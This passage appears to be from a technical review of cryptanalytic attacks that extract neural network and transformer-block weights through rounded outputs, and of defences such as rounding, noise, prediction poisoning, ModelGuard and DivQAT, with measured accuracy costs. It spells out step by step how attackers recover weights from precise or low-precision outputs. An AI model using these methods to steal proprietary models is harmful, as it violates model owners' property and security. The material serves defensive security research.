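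Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch together, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. If two neurons have weights (1, 2) and (1, 2.2) and their outputs have multipliers of 3 and 1, the slope changes are 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 2 + 1 × 2.2 = 8.2. The ratio is 2.05, which matches neither neuron. If both neurons had weights (1, 2), the changes would be 4 and 8, which have the right ratio, and the attacker could replace both with a single neuron. The defence therefore needs neurons that are similar enough to switch together but different enough for the mixture to mislead the attacker.

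Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks, most of them with two hidden layers. The attack took between 14 minutes and four hours on the unprotected versions and did not succeed on any of the protected ones within the 48-hour limit. The paper's parameter counts match the first layer alone, so the times probably cover only that layer. On the seven networks trained to recognise digits, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point and rose in three cases.

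They also calculated the probability that a random input falls between the switching points of the two least similar neurons, where one is on and the other off. In one network the defence lowered this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. But the attacker searches for critical points rather than relying on random inputs. The search closes in on where a neuron switches, and it can distinguish two neurons that switch very close together.

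In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues broke the defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They first checked whether similar neurons switch together. They tested six of the protected digit networks, taking 74 to 192 critical points from each and moving the input in 1,571 directions from every point. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no two first-layer neurons switched at once. With steps of 0.0001, two switched at once in 15 of about 300,000 trials on one network and never on the other five.

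The original attack had failed at a later stage, when it sorted measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if as few as ten of their 784 weight ratios agreed. Similar neurons easily pass that test, and one false match merges two groups. Wu and colleagues counted 50,074 false matches in the protected network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and none in the unprotected version. The false matches joined all 64 first-layer neurons into one group.

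Their replacement, SimBreak, finds the single scaling factor that best aligns two measurements across all the weights they share. It accepts a match only if the scaled weights agree closely and the biases agree under the same factor. This raised recovery of the first-layer weights, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100% on all six networks. The largest relative error was 2⁻²²·²⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The attack measures the weights with the same queries as the original.

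Wu and colleagues did not recover the signs or the later layers. Similar neurons might still make the signs hard to recover, since Foerster and colleagues found that voting often gives the wrong sign for a neuron whose weights are close to those of others. In these networks, though, the first layer has 784 inputs and at most 64 neurons, so an attacker should usually be able to change one neuron's sum at a time and avoid voting. This would not work on a transformer block with more hidden neurons than inputs.

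## Rounding the outputs of transformer blocks

Noman and colleagues attacked tiny networks through rounded outputs, and each network returned a single number. A language model block has millions of parameters and returns hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its activation function is often smooth, so its output has no kinks for an attacker to find. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which bend only in a narrow region and are nearly straight elsewhere. Two other groups have attacked the kinds of block used in current language models and measured how rounding affects the resulting copies.

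### Gated blocks and number formats

A transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In many current language models the feed-forward part is gated. It applies two linear layers to the same input *x*, passes one result through an activation function σ, multiplies the two results entry by entry and applies a third linear layer:

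*y* = *W*ₒ(σ(*W*g *x*) ⊙ (*W*u *x*))

Each hidden unit therefore has a row of gate weights *g*, a row of value weights *u* and a column of output weights *o*, and it contributes σ(*g·x*)(*u·x*)*o*. The common SwiGLU version uses SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) for σ. For example, a unit with one input, gate weight 2, value weight 1 and output weight 3 computes 3 × SiLU(2*x*) × *x*. For *x* = 1 this is 3 × 1.7616 × 1 ≈ 5.285.

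Computers usually store these values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and a separate exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The four formats in the experiments differ in how many significant digits they keep and how large a number they can represent.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest rounding error, relative to the number | Largest value |
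|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.05% | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.4% | 3 × 10³⁸ |

In floating-point formats, the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In BF16 it is 0.00006 near 0.01, 0.0078 just above 1 and 0.5 near 100. Noman and colleagues tested rounding with the same spacing everywhere, which turned very small outputs into zero. Floating-point formats keep nearly all their digits for small outputs, which helps an attacker.

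An enclave can compute a transformer block at high precision and round only the output, or it can run the whole block in a low-precision format, which rounds the result of every step.

### Finding the gates from curvature

In August 2026, Shi and Fu published an attack on isolated gated blocks without biases. The attack measures curvature, the rate at which the output's slope changes. The curvature of a single output is a square table with one row and one column per input. Each hidden unit adds a combination of two fixed tables, *gg*ᵀ and *gu*ᵀ + *ug*ᵀ. Only the multipliers change between inputs and between outputs. If *g* = (1, 2), the rows of *gg*ᵀ are (1, 2) and (2, 4), both multiples of *g*.

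In a block with *m* hidden units, every curvature table is a mixture of the same 2*m* tables. Shi and Fu measured the curvature of 128 outputs at 64 inputs, which gave 8,192 tables for a block with 3,072 units. They estimated the 6,144-dimensional space that contains these tables and searched it for tables of the form *vv*ᵀ. Each such table gave a candidate direction *v* for a gate. They did not prove that only true gates pass this test, and they checked the candidates against the real weights afterwards.

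The attacker measures each entry of a curvature table with four queries. If *a* and *b* are the two inputs in question and *h* is the step size, the estimate is

[*f*(*a*+*h*, *b*+*h*) − *f*(*a*+*h*, *b*−*h*) − *f*(*a*−*h*, *b*+*h*) + *f*(*a*−*h*, *b*−*h*)] / 4*h*²

If rounding changes each response by up to ε, the sum in the brackets can be wrong by 4ε and the estimate by ε/*h*². Making the step ten times shorter therefore multiplies the possible error by 100, compared with ten for a slope, which needs only one subtraction.

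Shi and Fu used a step of 0.003 for outputs in FP64. For an output near 1, the error in the curvature is then at most about 10⁻¹¹. The same step would allow an error of 0.007 in FP32 and more than 400 in BF16. They used steps of 0.3 for FP32 and 5 for BF16, which reduces the BF16 error to about 0.0002 for an output near 1. Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua, who developed the attack on a complete block, cite an analysis by Xu, Zhang and Wang (2026) of how extraction amplifies rounding errors.

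Long steps introduce a different error. The curvature changes along the way, so the four queries measure its average over a square around the starting point. Each table entry uses a square in different directions, so the table is no longer exactly a mixture of the 2*m* tables. For FP16, Shi and Fu took measurements with steps of 5 and 10 and combined them to cancel the largest part of this error.

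### Separating sign from size

The table *vv*ᵀ does not determine the sign of *v*, since it is the same for *v* and −*v*, or the gate's length. Shi and Fu recover the sign and length by comparing the responses to *x* and −*x*. The unit in the example returns 5.285 for *x* = 1 and 0.715 for *x* = −1, so half the sum of the responses is 3 and half the difference is 2.285. If the gate weight were −2, the responses would be −0.715 and −5.285, so half the sum would be −3, but half the difference would still be 2.285.

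This works because SiLU(*z*) equals *z*/2 plus a part that is the same for *z* and −*z*. The attacker can therefore fit the sizes to the half-differences without knowing any signs. The half-sums are then linear in the signs, so the attacker can find the signs of all the gates with a single least-squares fit.

The attacker varies the size of the input to separate the length of the gate from the other weights. In the example, half the difference is about 3*x*³ for very small *x* and about 3*x*² for large positive *x*. These coefficients equal *c*²*k*/4 and *ck*/2, where *c* is the gate's length and *k* is the product of the value and output weights. So *c*²*k* = 12 and *ck* = 6, which gives *c* = 2 and *k* = 3. Shi and Fu used inputs with entries of typical size 0.04 and 30. As with the scale of a ReLU neuron, no query can separate the value weight from the output weight.

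### What rounding did to the copies

With FP64 outputs, the attack worked on six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model. After a long refinement, the copies had median errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's size, but they covered only 128 of each layer's 1,024 outputs. A copy of a block from Gemma-3-1B covered all 1,152 inputs and outputs, with a median error of 0.5%.

Shi and Fu then computed one Qwen layer in FP64 and rounded only the values it returned. They attacked 192 of the layer's inputs and 128 of its outputs, and compared each reconstructed copy with the unrounded block on 4,096 random inputs.

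| Format of the returned list | Gate candidates found, of 3,072 | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3,071 | 0.8% | 16% |
| FP16 | 3,072 | 1.9% | 20% |
| BF16, relaxed criteria | 2,975 | 8.0% | 23% |

For BF16, they had to accept candidates that fitted the measured curvature up to ten times less well, and they say the result does not support recovery under the normal criteria. The candidate counts also don't guarantee that each candidate matches a real gate.

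Rounding hurt the attack. On the same part of the same layer, a copy made from unrounded outputs had a median error of about 0.08% before the long refinement, a tenth of the error with FP32 outputs. But going from FP32 to BF16 made the rounding 65,536 times coarser and the error only ten times larger. If an error of a few percent is good enough for the attacker, rounding to any of these formats is weak protection.

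The protection also depended on the version of the attack Shi and Fu used. Before they added the measurements at several input sizes, the mismatch between the copy's curvature and the measured curvature was 0.46 for FP32 and 0.51 for BF16. Afterwards it was 0.03 for FP32 and 0.14 for BF16. A defender who tested only the earlier version would have concluded that even FP32 outputs were safe.

### Running the whole block in BF16

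Shi and Fu also attacked the Qwen layer while it ran entirely in BF16 on vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The copy's median error was 4.6%, and its error exceeded 7.7% for one input in ten. The median was lower than the 8.0% for output rounding alone, but the attacker saw 512 outputs instead of 128, which gave more measurements of every hidden unit. We therefore can't tell from these two tests which kind of rounding protects better.

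The typical recovered gate direction had a cosine of 0.9999 to the true one. The worst match had a cosine of 0.05, so the attack missed at least one gate. Three other small models, running in FP16, FP32 and TF32 (a reduced-precision variant of FP32), gave median errors of 0.9%, 0.3% and 0.9%. Shi and Fu ran each test once, and the models differ in width and activation function, so the differences in error may have little to do with the formats.

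Low-precision arithmetic protected the stored weights much better than it protected the block's behaviour. In the BF16 run, 2.19% of the 2.75 million recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly, and 6.38% were within one BF16 step. When the outputs are precise, storing weights in BF16 helps an attacker who wants the exact values, because the attacker can round a good estimate to the nearest BF16 value. Shi and Fu recovered 81% of 9.4 million weights exactly this way, using FP64 outputs from part of a Llama-3.2-1B block.

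*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a study of power measurements, describes one reason exact weights are hard to recover from rounded arithmetic. Two weights that differ only in their last digit often produce the same partial sum after rounding. When this happens, an attacker cannot tell from that sum which weight is correct, although either one reproduces it.

### Reaching the feed-forward part of a complete block

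Zheng and colleagues (December 2026) attacked a complete transformer block. The block takes each token as a list of numbers, normalises the numbers by dividing them by their typical size, applies attention and adds the result to the original list. It then normalises again, applies the feed-forward part and adds that result too. The attacker chooses the input lists directly and sees only the block's output for the last token.

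Attention divides a total weight of 1 among a query's tokens, so if the query has only one token, every attention head gives it a weight of 1. The heads together then act as one linear layer with a weight matrix *M*. An attacker who knows *M* can calculate the feed-forward part's input and subtract the residual that bypasses it from the block's output. Each query therefore gives the attacker an input and output of the feed-forward part alone.

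For gated blocks, the attack uses extremely small inputs to find *M*. Near zero, a gated feed-forward part without biases produces only squares and higher powers of its input, so it contributes almost nothing compared with *M*. Taking half the difference between the responses to *x* and −*x* removes the squares as well. Zheng and colleagues first check whether the block still responds to entries of around 10⁻¹⁵, and it does in FP64, FP32 and BF16.

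FP16 cannot represent positive numbers much below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the attack's inputs become zero in that format. The attack then switches to entries of about 0.00007 and adds about 250 tokens of zeros to the query. Attention averages the zeros with the other tokens, which shrinks the signal inside the block. At the largest scale, this workaround required 65,536 extra queries.

Rounding an enclave's outputs to a fixed grid would stop the attack from using such tiny inputs, since every response to them would round to zero. It might not stop the attacker from finding *M*, because the version of the attack for ReLU blocks needs no tiny inputs. That version repeats one token several times and ends the query with a token of zeros. Adding copies increases the signal that bypasses the feed-forward part, while the normalisation keeps the feed-forward input almost constant, so the rate at which the output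 changes with the number of copies reveals *M*. Neither group tested rounding to a fixed grid.

### Fitting a wider network

Finite differences work badly on this block. In BF16, the rounding error grows too large when the attacker divides it by the square of a short step. The normalisation layers also cause difficulty because moving the token in a straight line does not move the feed-forward input in a straight line.

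Zheng and colleagues instead first train a substitute for the feed-forward part on responses to inputs of ordinary size, which is in effect distillation, and then do the algebra. At the largest scale, they used about 164,000 responses for a ReLU block and 37,000 for a gated one. Each response has the usual rounding error, but the attacker never divides that error by a small number, and errors in different responses partly cancel in the fit.

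The substitute starts with more hidden units than the target, twice as many for ReLU blocks. A substitute of the same width tends to settle into a poor fit that leaves out some of the target's neurons. A wider one has spare units and may use several to represent one neuron. If the target contains 3 max(0, *x* − 1), the substitute might contain max(0, *x* − 1) and 2 max(0, *x* − 1), which the attacker can add together. It might also contain max(0, *x* − 5) and −max(0, *x* − 5), which cancel.

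Zheng and colleagues prove that if the fit is exact, every target neuron that switches within the fitted region appears among the merged units, and every group that does not belong to the target cancels. Because real fits are approximate, the attack ranks the merged units by how much bend they add to the output, keeps as many as the target has neurons, and retrains the smaller network.

For gated blocks, the attacker calculates the curvature from the substitute's own weights, without subtracting rounded outputs. The attacker averages the curvature over a cloud of nearby points and uses the same cloud for every entry, so the average remains a mixture of the 2*m* tables. This was not guaranteed with Shi and Fu's long steps. Zheng and colleagues then search for gate directions as Shi and Fu did, and again use opposite inputs to find the signs.

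Once the feed-forward part is known, the attacker can work out the attention part's output for longer queries. Negating every token leaves the attention weights unchanged and flips the sign of the attention output, so a query and its negative together usually determine that output. Zheng and colleagues use sequences of two and seven tokens to separate the heads. Finally, they adjust all the parameters together to match the copy's responses to the complete block's as closely as possible.

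### Errors close to the rounding itself

The attack succeeded in all 72 runs, on blocks with 2,128 to 1,049,088 parameters. Every target ran entirely in the format under test. The largest output error was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in FP64, 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ in FP32, 0.11% in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16.

The BF16 figure is only about twice the largest error from rounding a single BF16 number. It also includes the target's own errors, because Zheng and colleagues ran the copy in FP64 and compared it with the target's rounded outputs. Even a copy with the true weights would have disagreed with the target, possibly by nearly as much. Individual neurons were less accurate, with the worst off by 3.1% in BF16 in the largest ReLU block and by up to 8.9% in the smallest.

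At the largest scale, the attack used between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. Each response contained 256 numbers, so the attacker received roughly 65 to 120 numbers per parameter. For the gated block in BF16, the attack used 268,088 queries. Separating and reconstructing the attention heads took 69% of them, while the feed-forward part, which has about three quarters of the parameters, took 14%.

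Shi and Fu needed 9.9 million queries for 192 inputs of one Qwen layer, almost all of them to measure curvature directly. The number of curvature queries grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the feed-forward part, Zheng and colleagues use a number of queries proportional to the number of hidden units, with 36 per unit for large gated blocks. At that rate, a block as wide as Qwen's would take about 111,000 queries, but nobody has reported whether so few would be enough for trained weights.

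### Random weights and trained ones

Zheng and colleagues attacked only blocks with random weights. In 256 dimensions, random gate directions are almost perpendicular, which makes them easy to tell apart. Training can make gates more alike. In the Qwen layer, Shi and Fu linked every pair of gates whose directions had a cosine above 0.45. Most gates were not linked to any other, but the largest linked groups had about 100 members. Among a thousand random directions in 256 dimensions, even one pair with a cosine that high would be extremely unlikely.

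Zheng and colleagues' much lower BF16 error could therefore come from a better method, easier targets or both. Using the wider-network method to attack a trained block would settle this, and they list trained models as future work. Neither group started from the weights of a related public model, although someone holding a device often could.

As in the attack by Carlini and colleagues, errors would build up with depth in a larger shielded block. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measured this on a shortened image network, in an attack that also used side-channel information. The largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer with 32-bit data, and from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.00002 with higher precision. Zheng and colleagues describe a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues on small transformers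 with several layers. That attack had access to the final values for every token and used 128-bit arithmetic for the targets, which is far more precise than any low-precision format in practical use.

### What an enclave boundary would allow

Neither group ran its target in an enclave. Both attacks require freely chosen inputs and complete output vectors. The device's owner has these when unmasked activations cross the boundary before and after the block. The owner might see more than Zheng and colleagues assumed, because the GPU would normally receive the outputs for every token, not just the last.

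The attack by Shi and Fu needs inputs of very different sizes, so it matters where normalisation happens. If the GPU normalises the values before sending them to the enclave, the attacker can skip that step and send any values. If the enclave normalises them, a large input reaches the feed-forward part at about the same size as an ordinary one, and the measurement with entries of 30 becomes impossible. The attack by Zheng and colleagues already works through two normalisation layers.

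Their block has no positional encoding, the information about word order that most language models build into attention. Adding it would make the attention heads harder to recover. It should make little difference to recovering the feed-forward part, since a single token still gets an attention weight of 1 at any position. In a gated block, the feed-forward part contains most of the weights.

Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, including the number of hidden units and the activation function. The architecture is often public for models derived from open ones. For other models, the timing attack by Park and colleagues suggests that SGX may not keep it secret.

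Shi and Fu suggest that services could look for pairs of opposite inputs and the regular pattern of finite differences, but they did not test this. Such a detector would miss the random single-token queries that Zheng and colleagues use for the feed-forward part of ReLU blocks, although other stages of their attack send opposite pairs.

Evidence from trained models with exposed activations comes from cryptographic secure inference, where some designs save time by letting the client see intermediate activations in shuffled order. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) aligned the shuffled activations from different queries and recovered weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, two small language models, for about $1 in queries. By their measure, the recovered weights differed from the originals by between 0.0001 and 0.01.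 The attack used activations from inside the network, so it is weak evidence about an enclave that exposes only a block's input and output, but it suggests a risk for designs that send activations across the boundary at every layer.

### When the number format creates a signal

A badly chosen low-precision format can add information, although low precision usually removes it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that compute with integers modulo a fixed number, as masking schemes like Slalom's do. If such a system represents values from −50 to 50 modulo 101, adding 1 to 50 gives −50. A hidden sum that rises smoothly past the limit therefore jumps from the top of the range to the bottom.

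The jump occurs where a neuron's weighted sum reaches a known limit, so every jump the attacker locates gives a linear equation in that neuron's weights, which a smooth activation function would otherwise hide. A jump across the whole range is also far easier to detect in rounded outputs than a small change of slope. Zhang and colleagues recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activations at much lower precision than the attack by Asselineau and colleagues needs. Their targets were not enclave systems, but they included eight networks with layers that widen, as the feed-forward part of a transformer does.

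A designer can avoid the jumps by choosing a modulus large enough for every input the enclave accepts and having the enclave reject larger inputs. Clamping the sum at the limit would be worse, because the output would then have a kink there, as in a ReLU network.

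## What rounding and noise cost in accuracy

Rounding and noise change the answers that both customers and attackers receive. Comparing defences therefore means measuring, at each setting, how much accuracy honest users lose and how closely the attacker's best copy agrees with the target. Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each defence. The better defence leaves the attacker with a worse copy for the same loss to users.

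Accuracy and attack success have to be measured on the same network, returning the same kind of values, against an attacker who knows the defence. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) plots this kind of trade-off for models that recommend decisions, such as which short videos to show. Nobody appears to have published such a plot for rounding or noise at an enclave boundary in the middle of a network. Engineers have measured the accuracy of rounded networks and cryptanalysts have attacked rounded blocks, but the studies that measure both accuracy and attack success look at the network's final output.

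### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

An error in a classifier's final scores changes the predicted label only if it changes which score is largest. Errors of 0.1 cannot change the label if the two scores are 3.5 and −1.5, but they can if the scores are 2.02 and 1.98.

*FIMA-Q* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to estimate how small errors in a block's output affect the model's predictions. If Δ*z* is the list of errors, the predicted probabilities shift by about ½Δ*z*ᵀ*F*Δ*z* in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The matrix *F* describes how sensitive the predictions are to each entry and each pair of entries in the output.

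Suppose the block produces the final scores for two classes, and the network gives each class a probability of 50%. Errors of 0.1 and −0.1 in the scores shift the probabilities by 0.005 on this measure. Errors of 0.1 and 0.1 have no effect, because only the difference between the scores matters. If the network gives one class a probability of 99%, errors of 0.1 and −0.1 shift the probabilities by only 0.0002. A designer could confine the errors to directions that hardly affect predictions, so users would lose little accuracy, but then the errors in the attacker's copy would also be mainly ones that hardly affect predictions.

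Any noise on the label itself lowers accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and the enclave changes 10% of its labels at random, accuracy falls to roughly 81%. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this defence at the same 10% rate and concluded that its extraction attack remained difficult to defend against.

Errors can also build up when a network crosses the boundary many times. If each crossing adds an independent error of typical size σ, and the layers between crossings multiply existing errors by *g*, then after *L* crossings the total error has variance σ²(1 + *g*² + … + *g*^(2(*L*−1))). With 32 crossings, the typical error is 2.3σ if *g* = 0.9, 5.7σ if *g* = 1 and 46σ if *g* = 1.1. A single shielded block avoids most of this buildup, while a design with only the nonlinear steps in the enclave crosses the boundary at every layer. Training can also reduce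 the buildup. *REAL-Q* (2026), a method for compressing language models, adjusts its training schedule to correct errors from early blocks instead of amplifying them.

### Activations with eight, four or two bits

The best evidence on how much rounding reduces accuracy for users comes from quantization, which stores a network's numbers in few bits to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow only 16. Quantization experiments usually round the inputs to linear layers throughout the network, so the same rounding at a single boundary should normally lower accuracy less.

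*Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested text models with a format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. The table gives each model's performance as a share of its 16-bit original's. The weights have four bits throughout, so the differences within a row come from the activations.

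| Model | Method | 8-bit activations | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RRQ | 99.55% | 99.17% | 98.16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | BFQ | 93.82% | 81.47% | 0.70% |
| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | RRQ | 97.60% | 97.29% | 96.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain rounding | 97.68% | not reported | 94.98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FlatQuant | 98.43% | not reported | 96.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SpinQuant | 95.28% | not reported | 87.25% |

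With eight-bit weights and activations, Llama kept between 98.87% and 100.65% of its accuracy, depending on the method. Eight-bit activations therefore reduce these models' accuracy very little, while the loss from four-bit activations depends heavily on the rounding method.

Image classifiers can work at lower precision if their training takes the rounding into account. *StableQAT* (2026) rounded both the weights and activations of Swin-T, which scores 81.0% on the ImageNet benchmark at full precision. The rounded model scored 81.98% with four bits, 81.02% with three and 75.86% with two. The smaller DeiT-T fell from 73.8% at full precision to 73.08% with four bits, 69.80% with three and 56.31% with two.

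BFQ collapses in the table because of outliers, a few activations far larger than the rest. BFQ uses one scale for all of a token's activations. If these are 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 70, a four-bit scale that reaches 70 has steps of 10, and the first three all become zero. In examples from Qwen3-VL-8B, Kang and colleagues found that this kind of rounding turned more than 99.7% of a token's activations into zeros. Their method, RRQ, spreads each outlier over its neighbours with a fixed rotation and gives each small group of numbers its own scale.

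In all three 8-billion-parameter models tested, restoring the last linear layer of every feed-forward block to full precision undid over 90% of the harm from four-bit rounding, as measured by how well the models predicted reference answers. That layer's inputs are the outputs of the gated nonlinear step, which an enclave returns if it shields only the nonlinear steps. Coarse rounding may therefore reduce accuracy particularly sharply in that layout.

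Other results also suggest that activations are harder to round than weights. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that at four bits the errors from rounding weights and activations roughly add up, and activations usually contribute more. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reached the same conclusion and did not consider four-bit activations reliable with the software it tested. Even eight bits can be too few. In *TrackCore-F* (2025), a transformer for tracking subatomic particles had an accuracy of 0.97 before quantization, 0.90 with 16-bit activations and 0.71 with eight-bit activations.

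The most accurate quantization method isn't necessarily a good defence. Giving each small group of activations its own scale preserves small activations for the attacker as well as the customer, because the GPU needs the scales to use the numbers. The attacker can also reverse a fixed rotation. Rounding everything to one fixed grid would hide more from the attacker but probably reduce accuracy more.

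Networks that tolerate coarse rounding may also tolerate an imprecise copy. Rounding 32 normally distributed values to four bits with a shared scale leaves a typical error of about 10% of their size. The 8-billion-parameter models using RRQ kept at least 96% of their performance with similar rounding at layer after layer. Shi and Fu's copy of a single block running in BF16 had a median error of 4.6%, so replacing the original block with the copy might do little harm. The comparison is rough, because a copy's errors may follow a pattern that rounding errors do not.

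### What is known at an intermediate boundary

BF16 is the clearest case of a setting that loses almost no accuracy but fails to stop extraction. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues treats BF16 as the unrounded standard, and attackers have recovered transformer blocks from BF16 outputs with small errors. The studies that measured accuracy for activations with eight bits or fewer did not run extraction attacks on the same models. The step-spacing attack stopped working reliably somewhere between 18 and 16 bits, but it was tested on tiny networks.

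Measurements of noise at a boundary are just as one-sided. *All Rivers Run to the Sea*, by Niu, Ali and colleagues, describes Delta, a system that hides users' images, not the model's weights, from the operator of a GPU. The enclave runs the first layer of an image classifier and splits the activation in two. The main part contains most of the information and stays in the enclave, where a small network processes it. The enclave adds noise to the remainder, reduces each number to a single bit and sends the bits to a larger network on the GPU. It then adds the two networks' scores.

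The table compares Delta with adding noise to the whole activation, at the same level of privacy for the images. The classifier is ResNet-18, trained with the noise added.

| Dataset | Noise on the whole activation | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.3% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | 34.4% | 65.9% |

How much a defence reduces accuracy therefore depends greatly on what crosses the boundary. One bit per number was enough for Delta because the most important information never left the enclave. But Niu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recover weights. Hiding an image requires a single response to reveal little, whereas someone stealing weights can average over thousands of responses.

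### Rounding the final scores

In 2016, researchers tested rounding on the final outputs of softmax classifiers, which turn the outputs of a linear layer into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities is a linear function of the input, so an attacker with exact probabilities can solve for the weights. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copied models less accurate, but they were still much more accurate than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected several decision trees better, because the attack on those used the scores to tell the branches apart.

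Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard study tested rounding and several other defences against several attacks on larger image classifiers. The attacker submitted 50,000 ordinary images, tried to restore the original scores and trained a network of the same design as the target. The table gives results for a ResNet50 trained on the 256 categories of the Caltech256 dataset. Distortion is the largest total change to any list of scores, and cannot exceed 2. The basic attack trains directly on whatever the service returns.

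| Defence | Target's accuracy | Distortion | Copy's accuracy, basic attack | Copy's accuracy, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.67% | 0 | 83.00% | 83.00% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 85.67% | 1.00 | 79.53% | 81.76% |
| Prediction poisoning | 85.67% | 1.00 | 66.20% | 82.80% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 84.16% | 2.00 | 76.22% | 82.78% |
| ModelGuard-W | 85.67% | 1.00 | 56.02% | 80.83% |
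| ModelGuard-S | 85.67% | 1.00 | 71.72% | 75.17% |
| Label only | 85.67% | 1.99 | 72.47% | 75.81% |

Rounding scores to one decimal neither reduces accuracy nor prevents extraction. If the unrounded scores for an image are 0.62, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.04, the customer receives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and the first class still wins. Accuracy over the whole test set stays at 85.67%. The attacker still learns that the second class scored higher than the third, which a label would not reveal.

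Without a defence, the best copy was 7.19 percentage points more accurate than the best copy made from labels. With rounding, it was still 5.95 points more accurate, so rounding removed only about a sixth of the attacker's advantage from seeing scores. Fidelity fell only from 87.94% to 86.16%. But customers who need the scores lose information, since every score rounds to zero if no class scores as high as 0.05.

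### Scores chosen to mislead

Prediction poisoning introduces more deliberate errors. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), the service returns a weighted average of the true scores and a misleading set, which it picks to push the copy's training in as wrong a direction as possible. If the true scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the misleading scores are 0, 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.2, the service returns 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28. The label is still right, but the second and third classes have changed places. A higher weight protects the model better but eventually makes the label wrong.

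Against the basic attack, prediction poisoning ranked second among the defences in the table, cutting the copy's accuracy by almost 17 points without lowering the target's. Almost all of that protection disappeared when the attacker first estimated the original scores. Testing only the basic attack would have placed prediction poisoning above ModelGuard-S, which turned out to be much stronger.

Adaptive misinformation, another defence in the table, returns wrong scores mainly for inputs that look unlike the training data. It lowered the target's accuracy by 1.51 points and the best copy's by 0.22 points. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that strengthening this defence reduced another target's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14% on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes such defences as hard to use where customers care about quality.

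ModelGuard-S held up best among the defences that still return scores. For each label it keeps an ordered list of score sets and returns the first one close enough to the true scores. If none is close enough, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. Many different predictions therefore produce the same answer, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. Choosing the first match keeps the answer to a repeated query the same as the list grows. A changed answer would reveal more about the true scores, as Tang and colleagues showed with a version that always chose the nearest entry. On Caltech256, sending every query twice changed 2,335 of 50,000 answers, and averaging the two answers in those cases cut the error in the recovered scores by about a third.

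On Caltech256, ModelGuard-S limited the attacker to about what labels alone would give, but its scores were more useful to customers, who can use them to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. The scores remained good for this at distortions up to 0.75, while labels were no better than chance. ModelGuard-S also adds little computation, unlike prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-W, which slowed responses considerably.

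ModelGuard-S gave much weaker protection on CIFAR-10. The best copy reached 87.86% accuracy without the defence and 85.36% with it, while the target scored 93.70%. With so few categories, the label alone gives the attacker most of the information they need.

Inside an enclave, ModelGuard-S would also have to save its list in a form the device's owner could not erase or roll back. The list starts empty, so the first answer for each label is always exact. If the owner could restart the enclave with an empty list before each query, they could get exact scores for every input. Tang and colleagues designed the defence for an online service, whose customers cannot reset the list.

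### Training a network to resist copying

*DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) trains the network itself to give misleading scores. Ordinary quantization-aware training simulates rounding while adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. DivQAT also rewards the rounded network for giving different probabilities from the original, unrounded one, by minimising the usual classification loss minus α times the KL divergence between the two networks' probabilities. A larger α makes the rounded network diverge more but lowers its accuracy somewhat.

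They tested ResNet-18 classifiers on four image datasets, including German traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). They also tested Deception, an earlier defence that alters the scores after training. The table gives the target's error rate, then the copy's, for KnockoffNets, the attack that generally worked best. KnockoffNets used up to 50,000 queries.

| Dataset | Ordinary quantized training | DivQAT | Deception | Both defences |
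|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% / 20.4% | 20.0% / 23.5% | 15.6% / 24.2% | 16.2% / 26.9% |
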